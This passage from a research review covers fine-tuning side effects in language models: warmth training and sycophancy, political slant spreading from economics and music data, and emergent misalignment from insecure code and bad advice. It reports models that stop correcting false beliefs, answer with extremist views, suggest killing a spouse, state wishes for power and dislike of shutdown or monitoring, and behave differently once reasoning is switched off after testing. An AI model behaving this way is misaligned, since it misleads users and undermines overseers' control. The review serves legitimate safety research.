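The critique provides little evidence about agreement with false beliefs. Its sycophancy test covers opinions on philosophy, politics and language research. Before warmth training, the models already sided with the user 94 to 96 per cent of the time, so the training could barely raise that figure.

### Did the rewriting soften the corrections?

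Suppose a user says that cold weather causes colds, and the original answer says that it doesn't. A warm rewrite might read, "I can see why it feels that way, and lots of us do get ill in winter." Both statements are true, but the rewrite leaves out the correction. A model trained on such answers would learn to leave mistakes uncorrected because the corrections are missing, not because the tone is warm.

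The Oxford team compared 50 of the 3,667 rewrites with the originals. If GPT-4o had softened 3 per cent of the answers, or about 110, a random check of 50 would have had a 22 per cent chance of missing them all. In other experiments, about a hundred examples have been enough to change a model's tone, although here the softened answers would be mixed with thousands of others.

The cold models provide some evidence against this explanation. The preprint indicates that GPT-4o made the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones. A correction lost in the first rewrite would then also be missing from the second, yet the cold models remained accurate.

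Prompting provides more evidence because it involves no rewritten answers. A system prompt with much the same warmth instructions raised Qwen 32B's errors by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 when the user stated a false belief, so Qwen must already have associated warmth with inaccuracy to some extent. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human writing, and that fine-tuning strengthens the link between warmth and inaccuracy. But the same prompt made Llama 70B 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions, while fine-tuning made it 4.8 points less accurate. Something in the fine-tuning beyond the idea of being warm must have affected that model's accuracy.

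Training on accurate food-safety answers written in a wellness-magazine tone made GPT-4.1 more credulous, another sign that tone can have an effect without false content. Removing bad examples may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues cite work by Engels and Nanda (2026) in which supervised fine-tuning on carefully filtered data still produced it.

The developer could test the two explanations by writing four sets of answers to the 200 health conversations, warm or neutral, with or without the correction. If training on warm corrections produced a model as accurate as training on neutral ones, the Oxford result would probably come from what the rewriting did to the answers.

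### Disagreeable users and warm answers

In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) changed the user's side of the conversation as well. In most friendly dialogues, the assistant is warm while doing what the user wants, so a model may learn warmth and compliance together. Cheung and Yang had GPT-4o make the users sceptical and blunt, traits that psychologists call low agreeableness, and write warm, calming answers that didn't return the hostility.

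They trained four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on about 3,100 examples from the same collection as the Oxford data. The table gives the percentage of 300 harmful instructions that each model did not refuse. "Warm answers" means that the answers were rewritten using the Oxford method, and "blunt users" means that only the user's messages were changed.

| Model | Before training | Warm answers | Blunt users | Blunt users and calming answers |
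|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 38 | 52 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 8B | 96 | 56 | 22 | 28 |
| Qwen 7B | 40 | 49 | 36 | 41 |
| Mistral 7B | 61 | 36 | 32 | 27 |

All four models resisted harmful instructions better after training with blunt users and calming answers than after ordinary warmth training. After correcting for the four comparisons, only the difference for Llama is clearly significant. On a second set of 265 harmful prompts, training with blunt users and calming answers gave better results in three models and worse results in Qwen. Training with blunt users and unchanged answers gave the lowest rates of compliance in three of the four models, but added little or no warmth.

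The disagreeable users may not have caused the improvement. GPT-4o wrote the calming answers under instructions to refuse harmful requests where necessary and to avoid sycophantic agreement, and the Oxford instructions contained neither rule. Training on calming answers to the original users would show how much those rules contributed. Training on the original, unrewritten conversations would show whether the disagreeable users helped at all, since any set of well-behaved answers might have made Llama refuse more.

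The scoring is also crude. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of about 30 phrases such as "I cannot", so an apologetic but evasive answer could count as one. In one published example, the model avoided giving harmful code by repeating the same overview of a hacking tool in all five turns. MMLU scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points. Cheung and Yang did not test whether their models corrected false beliefs, so their data may make a warm model safer without making it more truthful.

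Ordinary warmth training increased harmful compliance in two of Cheung and Yang's four models, whereas the Oxford models kept refusing. Cheung and Yang used smaller models and a learning rate 20 times higher, and trained for up to five epochs instead of two. Their Llama had almost no safety training, while the Oxford version of Llama 8B refused 98 per cent of harmful requests before warmth training. Light warmth training probably leaves refusals intact in a model with strong safety training, but heavier training may weaken them in a model with less.

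Training on dialogues that haven't been rewritten can also cause the harm. After training on 1,431 dialogues from an existing empathy data set, Qwen's rate of harmful compliance rose from 40 to 75 per cent and Mistral's from 60 to 88 per cent. Dialogues from another set, written to provide emotional support, raised Qwen's rate to 55 per cent and lowered Mistral's to 44 per cent. The effect evidently depends as much on the content of the empathetic data as on its warmth.

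### Whether warmth and accuracy can be separated

A good reply to an upset user who is wrong has to be both warm and accurate, so it matters whether a model can learn one trait without losing the other.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat with one internal pattern for warmth and another for sycophancy. Adding warmth raised the warmth score from 61.5 to 66.0 and left sycophancy almost unchanged, at 84.5 against 85.0. Subtracting sycophancy cut that score to 46.0, but also cut warmth to 26.5. After they removed the overlap between the two patterns and steered both at once, sycophancy was 51.5 and warmth recovered to about 43. The traits therefore seem partly separable, and subtracting sycophancy reduced warmth more than adding warmth changed sycophancy. However, the increase in warmth was small,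 and sycophancy was already near its ceiling.

Results for role-play are similarly mixed. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models. But most models were less sycophantic when playing a character than when playing none.

A developer could also reserve warmth for conversations that need it. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the Oxford warmth prompt, its trivia score fell from 73 to 62 per cent. Part of that fall may come from the scoring, which required an exact match and could penalise a chatty but correct answer. With a prompt that limited warmth to emotional subjects, the model scored 75 per cent.

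They then had GPT-4o write new answers to 4,803 prompts, most of them similar to the test tasks. In one version every answer was warm, while in the other the tone varied with the task, with firm answers for users who were wrong and warm ones for distressed users. Uniform warmth lowered the three models' scores by no more than 3 points on myths, trivia or medicine, which suggests that training on warm answers need not make a model lose factual knowledge. Adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the prompt did not consistently lower the scores of the two warm models tested this way more than those of the originals.

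Honesty was more sensitive to tone. In one test, a model is pressed to support a falsehood, and its reply is compared with its stated belief. The uniformly warm models were honest in 27, 22 and 55 per cent of cases, compared with 42, 51 and 62 per cent for the models with varied tone. The smallest difference, between 55 and 62 per cent, could be due to chance because the test had only 125 questions. The models with varied tone were also less warm. Six automatic judges rated the empathy of each model's replies, and the uniformly warm version came first in 17 of 18 comparisons with the other two versions.

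## How narrow opinions spread to politics, identity and self-description

Warmth training used conversations on many subjects, so it could show how a stance changes other behaviour but not how the stance spreads from one subject to another. Testing that spread requires training data on a single subject. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 answers about economics, music, workplace policy or food safety, then asked it about subjects as remote as criminal justice and gardening.

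### Two hundred answers about economics

The economics data consist of 200 questions with three sets of answers, all in dry academic prose. One question is what determines the best tax base for raising revenue. In the right-leaning set, the assistant favours low taxes on consumption and warns that taxes on capital discourage investment. In the left-leaning set, it favours taxing capital income and wealth, with more money for enforcement. In the balanced set, it weighs efficiency, fairness and administrative cost. An economist could defend any of the three answers, and the data passed moderation.

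Graham and colleagues also rewrote the answers in the usual tone of a chat assistant, keeping the content and structure. The table shows how far training on each version moved the model on ten subjects that were not in the training data. Scores run from 0 (right) to 1 (left), so a negative number is a shift to the right.

| Subject | Right-leaning, academic | Right-leaning, assistant | Left-leaning, academic | Left-leaning, assistant | Balanced, academic |
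|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 | +0.17 | −0.11 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | −0.11 | +0.20 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.24 | +0.17 | +0.16 | −0.10 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | −0.09 | +0.21 | +0.17 | −0.04 |
| Moral questions | −0.15 | −0.10 | +0.16 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | −0.12 | +0.23 | +0.18 | −0.05 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.23 | +0.17 | −0.05 |
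| Education | −0.21 | −0.22 | +0.19 | +0.18 | −0.06 |
| Relationships | −0.19 | −0.14 | +0.15 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.06 | +0.20 | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Average | −0.20 | −0.13 | +0.19 | +0.16 | −0.05 |

All the shifts in the four slanted columns differ measurably from zero. The slant also spread to everyday matters such as holiday plans and food. It barely changed answers to the 46 negative-control questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The training therefore had not simply pushed every answer in one direction.

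The assistant tone cut the average rightward shift by more than a third and the leftward shift by about a sixth, although it made almost no difference on education and the environment. This may be because the academic prose suggests a particular kind of speaker with opinions to match, while GPT-4.1 already writes in the assistant tone.

The balanced control also moved right on every subject. Graham and colleagues infer that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with the original model's views. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the model started left of centre and moved right because it learned to be balanced. On economics questions outside the training set, its score went from 0.54 to 0.50, the middle of the scale. In the replication on Google's Gemma-3, the original model scored between 0.57 and 0.65 on these ten subjects, and balanced training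 brought all ten scores to between 0.51 and 0.55. Learning to be balanced would also explain why balanced answers moved Gemma further right than right-leaning ones did.

The two slants had almost equal effects when measured from the original GPT-4.1, but when measured from the balanced control, the left-leaning answers moved the model by 0.24 on average and the right-leaning answers by 0.15.

### Musical taste and office advice

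Opinions about music spread at least as far. In one set of 100 short answers, the assistant prefers country to hip-hop because the storytelling feels real, and steers children away from filthy lyrics. In a second set, it prefers hip-hop, pop and indie. The country set moved GPT-4.1 an average of 0.22 to the right on the same ten subjects, and the hip-hop set moved it 0.15 to the left. Training on either set took about 19,000 tokens, compared with about 183,000 for a typical economics set.

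Graham and colleagues wrote these answers to suggest a conservative working-class American and a progressive city listener. A snobbish taste for classical music had a less consistent effect, moving the model 0.19 to the right on relationships, but 0.08 to the left on the environment and 0.10 to the left on non-Western politics. Graham and colleagues suggest that a haughty music professor does not clearly belong to either political side. In their workshop slides, they write that the models seem to take on specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing. They add that they do not really know the mechanism.

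They also tried data that a business might plausibly use. Sixty-two answers on matters such as pricing and revenue forecasts, written with a slant in either direction, shifted the model about three quarters as much as the economics sets did. The 50 workplace answers came even closer to matching those sets. In one, an employer asks about bringing everyone back to the office five days a week, and the assistant warns that such rules fall hardest on carers and disabled staff. A reader could easily guess which way that answer leans, but would find it much harder to foresee that 50 such answers would change what the model writes about criminal justice.

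### Extreme answers and leading questions

Some of the trained models endorsed claims far outside their fine-tuning data, including genetic explanations of racial gaps in test scores and the need for violence in politics. Many of the prompts that drew out these answers were leading. For example, they presented a bigoted claim as already agreed or asked the model to argue for one side.

The leading prompts are a poor measure of the slant's effect. In the first run, on 85 prompts about far-right views, the right-leaning and balanced economics models both scored 0.28 for extremity, against 0.09 for the original. On 85 prompts about far-left views, the right-leaning model rose from 0.11 to 0.31, more than on the far-right set. Training on any economics answers seems to have made the model more likely to go along with a provocative prompt. But when Graham and colleagues reran the far-right set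 with five answers per prompt instead of three, the right-leaning model scored higher than the balanced one, 0.40 against 0.29.

A better test uses eight neutral questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", with 20 answers to each. A judge labelled as extreme 28 per cent of the right-leaning model's answers, 51 per cent of the country-music model's, and none of the original model's or the balanced control's. The assistant tone again sharply reduced the right-leaning model's rate, to 2 per cent.

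These rates are imprecise because they rest on only eight questions, and the interval for the right-leaning model runs from 7 to 48 per cent. Extreme answers made up 70 per cent of that model's answers about Jewish people and none of those about gay marriage or women in leadership. A general conservative would not be expected to answer this way. Most of the questions name groups that the far right attacks, so the left-leaning model's rate of 1 per cent is weak evidence about left-wing extremism. Questions about landlords or billionaires would test that better. When asked about landlords, the hip-hop model called one who lives off inherited property "mostly a parasite".

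### Accurate advice in a wellness tone

The food-safety experiment separates tone from content more clearly. One set of 100 answers gave accurate advice on topics such as refrigerator temperatures, but in the style of a polished wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. A second set gave the same facts plainly, and a third gave pseudoscience.

Graham and colleagues then wrote 40 prompts in which users describe dangerous delusions or harmful plans, such as giving up insulin or chemotherapy. A judge scored each reply from 0 for validating the delusion to 1 for fully pushing back.

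| Training data | Pushback |
|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.74 |
| Food safety, plain and accurate | 0.82 |
| Food safety, accurate in a wellness tone | 0.58 |
| Food safety, pseudoscience | 0.10 |
| Supplement marketing | 0.59 |
| Business advice, right-leaning | 0.51 |
| Business advice, left-leaning | 0.73 |

When a user blamed a new 5G mast for intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the idea. The wellness-toned model gave a sympathetic reply that called the wish to take decisive action understandable. Its training data contained no false statements, and its score on school mathematics stayed within a point of the original's. Checking each answer for accuracy is therefore not enough for the developer of the health conversations.

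Training on right-leaning business advice lowered pushback more than training on the wellness tone did, even though the business answers have nothing to do with health. Graham and colleagues do not explain this. A model that has learned to help clients carry out their plans might also help with a bad plan, but that would not explain why the left-leaning business answers hardly changed the score. The paper gives no confidence intervals for pushback, so some of the differences may be noise.

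The wellness tone also spread to other subjects. On a scale from scientific rigour to credulity, the model moved towards credulity by 0.55 on architecture, 0.49 on religion and 0.42 on weather lore. However, it also moved by 0.27 on the negative control, a set of questions about jigsaws and other hobbies, and plain scientific training moved its answers to those questions by 0.27 the other way. Questions about hobbies leave little room for credulity, so the judge must have been scoring tone to some extent. The control therefore failed on this scale, although it had worked on the political one.

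### What a few examples in the prompt can predict

Fine-tuning takes time and money, so a quick, inexpensive way to preview its effects would be useful. Graham and colleagues conclude that putting five training examples in the prompt shifts the model in the same direction as fine-tuning, but not by the same amount. Their results support this for the left-leaning economics data, where five examples moved the original model by 0.15 on average across the ten subjects and fine-tuning moved it by 0.20.

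For the right-leaning data, putting five examples in the prompt did not predict the effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moved the model about 0.20 to the right, while the five examples moved it by only 0.01. On criminal justice, the examples moved it 0.11 to the left, while fine-tuning moved it 0.31 to the right. The classical-music examples also moved the model left on most subjects. GPT-4.1 already leans left, so a prompt that invites it to express a perspective on every topic may bring out that leaning wherever the examples give no guidance.

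Describing a character instead of giving examples has different faults. When told to be an economist who stresses market efficiency, GPT-4.1 moved 0.35 to the right on economics, further than fine-tuning moved it. The left-leaning description moved it by only 0.13. On other subjects, the descriptions changed the tone more than the opinions. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that right-authoritarian descriptions moved every tested model in the intended direction, but left-libertarian ones had mixed effects on the smaller models' economic answers.

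The number of examples may also matter. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a forum post by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, describes adding harmless biographical facts about Hitler to the prompt of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The change was abrupt, and the model identified as Hitler half the time after about six facts. If opinions behave similarly, five examples could fall just short of a threshold that ten would cross.

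A shift in the prompted model is therefore a useful warning, but the lack of a shift is only weak evidence that fine-tuning won't cause one. Asking another model to read the data and predict side effects may work better. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 64 training sets that looked ordinary to varying degrees. Machine learning researchers predicted a side effect correctly in 63 per cent of trials and a leading language model in 86 per cent, where guessing would have given 50 per cent.

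### Checking the judge and the choice of subjects

The forced-choice questions rule out bias from a grader. On those about criminal justice, the right-leaning model picked the left-coded option 26 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the balanced model and 100 per cent for the left-leaning one.

Graham and colleagues chose those subjects and questions themselves, so they also used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They measured how much closer each model's answers were to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

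| Training data | Partisan score (positive = closer to Democrats) |
|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | +0.047 |
| Economics, balanced | +0.034 |
| Economics, right-leaning | +0.008 |
| Economics, left-leaning | +0.072 |
| Country music | −0.058 |
| Hip-hop | +0.076 |

Each set moved the model in the same direction as in the judged tests, but the shifts were less dramatic than the extreme answers suggest. The right-leaning economics model moved closer to Republicans without moving away from Democrats, which is consistent with either becoming less one-sided or adopting Republican views. On race, the subject of many of its worst free-text answers, its partisan score was within 0.01 of the left-leaning model's. The two differed most on guns, by 0.24 in one survey. A model can apparently write inflammatory prose about a subject while its multiple-choice answers barely change, so neither kind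 of test can replace the other.

The shifts were also smaller in Gemma-3, the only other model tested. On the judge's scale, the economics sets moved Gemma-3 less than half as far as they moved GPT-4.1, and the workplace answers moved it about a third as far. Most of the shifts went in the same direction in both models, but a developer could not assume they would be the same size in another model.

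Testing a model on a fixed list of subjects can't reveal side effects that nobody thought to include. Ye and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which business-skills data used to train Claude Opus 4.7 unexpectedly made the released model more dishonest. Their own search produced 6,575 training sets with unexpected side effects across eight behaviours, including recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. Because they deliberately searched for such data, the count shows that harmless-looking sets can have these effects but doesn't measure how often they do.

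### Sports teams, bird names and Israeli food

If a taste in music can imply a political identity, a favourite sports team might too. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to name teams from coastal American states as its favourites, and another to name teams from the South. Each training set had just under 100 examples, all with the same question and only a team's name as the answer. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative.

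Terry asked nine political questions, to be answered with a digit from 0 to 9. The original model put at least 95 per cent of its probability on a single digit for eight of them. Both trained models spread their probability much more widely, and in similar ways. Their answers showed stronger support than the original's for both gun rights and abortion. Both sometimes answered 1 on support for gay marriage, while the original almost always answered 9.

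Terry offers two explanations besides a change in beliefs. The models may have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denies having, or they may have become less coherent. When Terry asked the Southern model to explain its rating of 1 for gay marriage, some replies defended the number, one said it should have been a 9, and another called marriage equality a basic human right. Another possible explanation is that the training data contain nearly a hundred different answers to the same question. The loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability over all of them, and it might then spread its probability over digits too. Training on favourite colours instead would show whether sport contributed to the result.

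The country-music answers were very short, but they included attitudes as well as names, which may be why they had a clear direction and the team names did not. Names alone are sometimes enough to shift a model's behaviour on other subjects, though. Ye and colleagues describe work by Betley and colleagues (December 2025), who trained a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as though it lived in the nineteenth century, on subjects unrelated to birds. In the same work, training on Israeli foods gave a model a pro-Israel slant.

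How far a narrow fine-tune spreads probably depends on how strongly the names in its examples point to one kind of speaker. Obsolete bird names appear mostly in old books, so a model trained on those books is likely to associate the names with that period. Support for a Southern football team is weak evidence of a speaker's politics, because people of every political view support those teams. A developer can't judge the risk by how harmless each answer looks, because the evidence about the speaker comes from what all the answers have in common.

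### Distance from the training subject

Cross-subject shifts also occur outside economics and music. Zhang, Yang and Wu (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, found that training a model on one political topic changed its stance on unrelated ones. It remains unclear whether the shift always fades with distance from the training topic, as it did for the liberal and conservative models in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026).

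In the music experiments, the shift seems to depend more on how political the new question is than on how closely it resembles the training data. Training on country music moved GPT-4.1 by 0.30 on criminal justice but by only 0.07 on leisure and aesthetics, which are much closer to music. The average shift was 0.11 on eight everyday subjects, half as large as on the ten more political ones. For the hip-hop set, the corresponding averages were 0.03 and 0.15. These results agree with the ICML study, where the training data were themselves political, so the questions that most resembled them were also the more political ones.

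Part of the pattern may come from the scale, because answers about food and drink have less room to score as left or right than answers about prisons. The health conversations would allow a fairer comparison, because a user can be plainly wrong on any subject. If training changed the model's responses to false beliefs about nutrition more than its responses to equally false beliefs about Napoleon, resemblance to the training subject would matter. If it changed both equally, the model would have learned something about false beliefs in general.

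### Claims to be conscious

A model's description of itself can spread just as an opinion about the world can. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 600 short claims to be conscious, such as a one-line confirmation that the AI is conscious. None of the data mentioned shutdown, monitoring or power, but they tested the model on 20 preferences about such topics.

Graham and colleagues repeated the test with two kinds of prompt. One included ten of the consciousness answers, and the other told the original model to pretend to be conscious. The table shows the percentage of replies that expressed each preference.

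| Preference | After fine-tuning | Ten examples in the prompt | Told to pretend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about humans | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Thinks AI improving itself is good on balance | 94 | 50 | 73 |
| Deserves moral consideration | 63 | 90 | 100 |
| Wants more power | 51 | 87 | 100 |
| Dislikes the deletion of its weights | 33 | 14 | 100 |
| Dislikes being shut down | 25 | 12 | 97 |
| Wants more autonomy | 9 | 9 | 80 |
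| Dislikes monitoring of its reasoning | 2 | 8 | 70 |
| Average of all 20 | 32 | 27 | 82 |

The fine-tuned model often claimed moral standing and power but rarely asked for autonomy or objected to monitoring, so it did not adopt a uniform desire for independence. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model gave each response, not how much fine-tuning changed that rate. Since an ordinary assistant might also say that it cares about humans, the rows about shutdown and deletion are more informative than the first row.

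The role-play instruction had by far the strongest effect. It asks for a conscious AI as people imagine one, and fiction has many resentful machines. The fine-tuned model had learned only a brief claim, mixed in with help on ordinary tasks. Putting ten examples in the prompt, as a quick preview of fine-tuning, gave nearly the same average result, but the two methods differed by an average of 14 points on individual preferences, and the prompted model showed a much stronger wish for power than the fine-tuned one.

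According to *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026), Chua and colleagues also found that the effects were smaller in the open models Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, and that the models that claimed to be conscious remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks.

### Training a model to talk about itself

To examine what "cooperative" might conceal, Ishikawa and colleagues wrote 100 questions about matters such as self-preservation, fear of death and independence, and used 90 of them to train five small open models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They used reinforcement learning, with the original version of each model scoring the answers for how strongly they expressed feelings and a sense of self. The trained models' answers described anxiety about ceasing to exist but still identified the models as AI.

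The comparison models had the same training with the reward reversed, which made them colder and more machine-like. Comparing the two kinds of model cancels out damage that any training of this kind would do, but a difference between them could come from the human-like training, the machine-like training or both.

When users volunteered an opinion before a question, the human-like model gave a definite answer more often than its counterpart in all five pairs, by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points. It was also correct more often, by 0.2 to 1.6 points, though for some models the gain was no larger than the variation between runs. When asked "Are you sure?", the human-like Llama model changed its answer 2.9 points more often than its counterpart, and the Gemma model 1.6 points more often. The three Qwen models showed no clear difference. The human-like models therefore gave definite answers more often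 but were not more likely to keep them when challenged, and a test of only one of these behaviours would not have revealed the other.

The human-like models scored 0.5 to 1.9 points lower in all five pairs on a test of common misconceptions. All these effects are small compared with those of warmth training. Reinforcement learning on 90 questions may change a model differently from supervised fine-tuning on 600 answers, so the study is only loosely comparable with the consciousness experiment.

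### Whether stated opinions affect behaviour

Almost every result so far concerns what a model says when asked for its view. A model that says it dislikes shutdown may do nothing to avoid it, and one that praises free markets may still write a fair summary of a tax proposal. Some of the shifts also look too shallow to count as beliefs. After right-leaning training, GPT-4.1 chose "starboard" over "port" 58 per cent of the time, up from 47 per cent, and after left-leaning training it turned left more often at imaginary forks in the road. Choices between east and west did not change. There is no political reason to prefer starboard, so part of the effect must come from associations between words.

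Some evidence suggests that trained opinions reach further than this. The liberal and conservative models in the ICML study also changed on a gender-bias task that didn't involve questions about their politics. The same study trained other models on articles about factory farming, gig work and excessive medical treatment. This changed the models' attitude on direct questions about the subject, but not on loosely related questions or in later tasks. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* concludes that opinions expressed in conversation carry over to actions more readily than beliefs taught as facts through documents. The two kinds of training also covered different subjects, so format may not fully explain the difference.

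The economics models would allow a more direct test. They were trained on the same questions and differ only in the slant of the answers, so an experimenter could give each model the same tasks, such as ranking grant applications or drafting a town's budget, without asking for an opinion. If the results differed as much as the models' stated views do, a slant in 200 answers about tax would affect people who never discuss politics with the model.

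## How narrow bad examples produce broad misconduct, and good ones the reverse

Most of the opinionated answers about tax and music were defensible individually. Training on answers that would harm the user can change a model far more drastically. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues released a preprint about a version of GPT-4o that they had trained only to write insecure code. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this effect emergent misalignment. *Nature* published the work in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

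### The insecure-code experiment

The training set had 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, while the original rarely did, according to the Nature Asia press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Betley and colleagues then asked the model open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would wish for. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, and coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, one reply suggested that having him killed "could be a fresh start", according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*.

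On eight questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and the original model gave none. The experimenters picked those questions after seeing the results, because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how often the model misbehaved on questions of this kind.

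### The same code for an honest purpose

Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison models. One learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers as the main model, but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither model became broadly misaligned.

The second comparison is more informative because the model trained on honest requests learned to write exactly the same code as the misaligned model, so the code alone cannot explain the misconduct. An assistant that slips a flaw into a stranger's program is careless or malicious, while one that gives a flawed program to a teacher who asked for it is helpful. Betley and colleagues suggested that training on the honest requests caused no misconduct because those answers can be explained without assuming bad intentions.

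The same would apply to the health conversations. "Cold weather causes colds" is a harmless reply to a user who wants a false statement for a quiz, but a bad one to a user who wants to know what causes colds. Someone who checked only the assistant's answers, without the users' messages, could not tell the two cases apart.

Another possible explanation is that training changed the model's weights less when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Such a request makes the code easier to predict, so the original model probably gave those answers a higher probability from the start. In other experiments with bad examples, misconduct usually rose as training loss fell, so a smaller change in the weights could account for part of the result. Experimenters could check this by training both models until their loss had fallen by the same amount.

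The honest purpose also gave less protection in a newer model. Dubiński and colleagues, who include some of the original experimenters, repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. On the standard questions, GPT-4.1 trained on the honest requests was almost never misaligned. But when the user claimed to be preparing class materials for a legitimate purpose, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o. Asked about gender roles in this way, one model replied that women belong in the kitchen. Versions trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the wording alone did not cause the misalignment. A stated purpose can therefore prevent most of the misconduct, but some may remain in conversations that resemble the training data.

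### Bad advice spreads more than bad code

Insecure code is unusual training data, and it is one of the weaker causes of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject they made separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers.

Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas, the first suggestions from the model trained on bad car advice were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not cause misconduct. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which were often absurd enough to read as jokes. Removing only the obvious mistakes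 from a training set would therefore leave the more harmful ones.

Wang and colleagues doubt that training on code is inherently safer than training on advice, because they produced the two kinds of examples by different methods. A model trained on code also sometimes answers an ordinary question with more code, which their judge did not count as misaligned.

The rates in other models also depend heavily on the training subject. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues (2025), who found that Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42 per cent of the time after training on bad medical advice and never after training on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8 per cent for a model trained on medicine, 34.5 per cent for finance and 27.3 per cent for sport, on 168 questions outside the training subjects. The differences between these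 three subjects are small compared with the gap between medical advice and code in Qwen3-32B.

### Resistant models, answer formats and reasoning

Training on insecure code makes many open models only slightly more likely to give misaligned answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Dickson (2025) trained nine such models on insecure code. After this training, 0.68 per cent of their answers were misaligned, about ten times the 0.07 per cent without it. The rate doubled when Dickson requested the answers in a structured data format. GPT-4o, trained mostly on ordinary chat, also gave more misaligned answers when it had to put them into a code-like template.

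Kaplan also reports that Qwen 2.5 models were relatively unaffected in the original study, although the effect appeared in the version specialised for coding. Nghiem and colleagues (2026) later made an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model misaligned with bad medical advice, so a model that resists one kind of bad example may be vulnerable to another.

Good behaviour before training doesn't offer much protection either. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that were best aligned at the start lost the most alignment, but they caution that these models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that supervised training on bad advice affected the normal GPT-4o about as much as a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. But when reinforcement learning rewarded another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, the versions without safety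 training behaved much worse afterwards than those with it.

Kaplan's own experiments show that a test can easily miss the change. He trained two small models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. As that share rose, Llama 3.1 8B became steadily more inclined to seek extra resources for itself and to comply with harmful requests. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, behaved like a model trained on correct advice even when three quarters of its examples were harmful, and changed visibly only at 90 per cent. When Kaplan switched off its reasoning, without retraining it, misconduct rose steadily with the harmful share. The written reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model was not planning harm and then hiding it. Filling the reasoning space with meaningless text also seemed to reduce misconduct, by roughly half as much as real reasoning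 did. A developer who tests a model with reasoning on, then turns it off to save money, could release a model that behaves quite differently from the one tested.

### What a single rate hides

Most studies of emergent misalignment report one number, the share of answers a judge considers misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that scores eight kinds of misconduct separately: abusive content, hostility to humanity, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, invented facts and sycophancy.

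The benchmark has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each behaviour. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models separately on each of 13 data sets, producing 104 models. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained a matched control on the same prompts with good answers. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice will probably give more of it.

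A behaviour that is already common has less room to increase. The benchmark therefore measures each change as a share of the remaining room:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(\text{after}) - r_b(\text{before})}{1 - r_b(\text{before})}$$

Here *r* is the share of answers that show behaviour *b*. If a model deceives in 60 per cent of answers before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the shift is 0.5, because the rate rose by 20 of the 40 percentage points by which it could have risen. The table gives the average shifts over the 13 data sets.

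| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Discrimination | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
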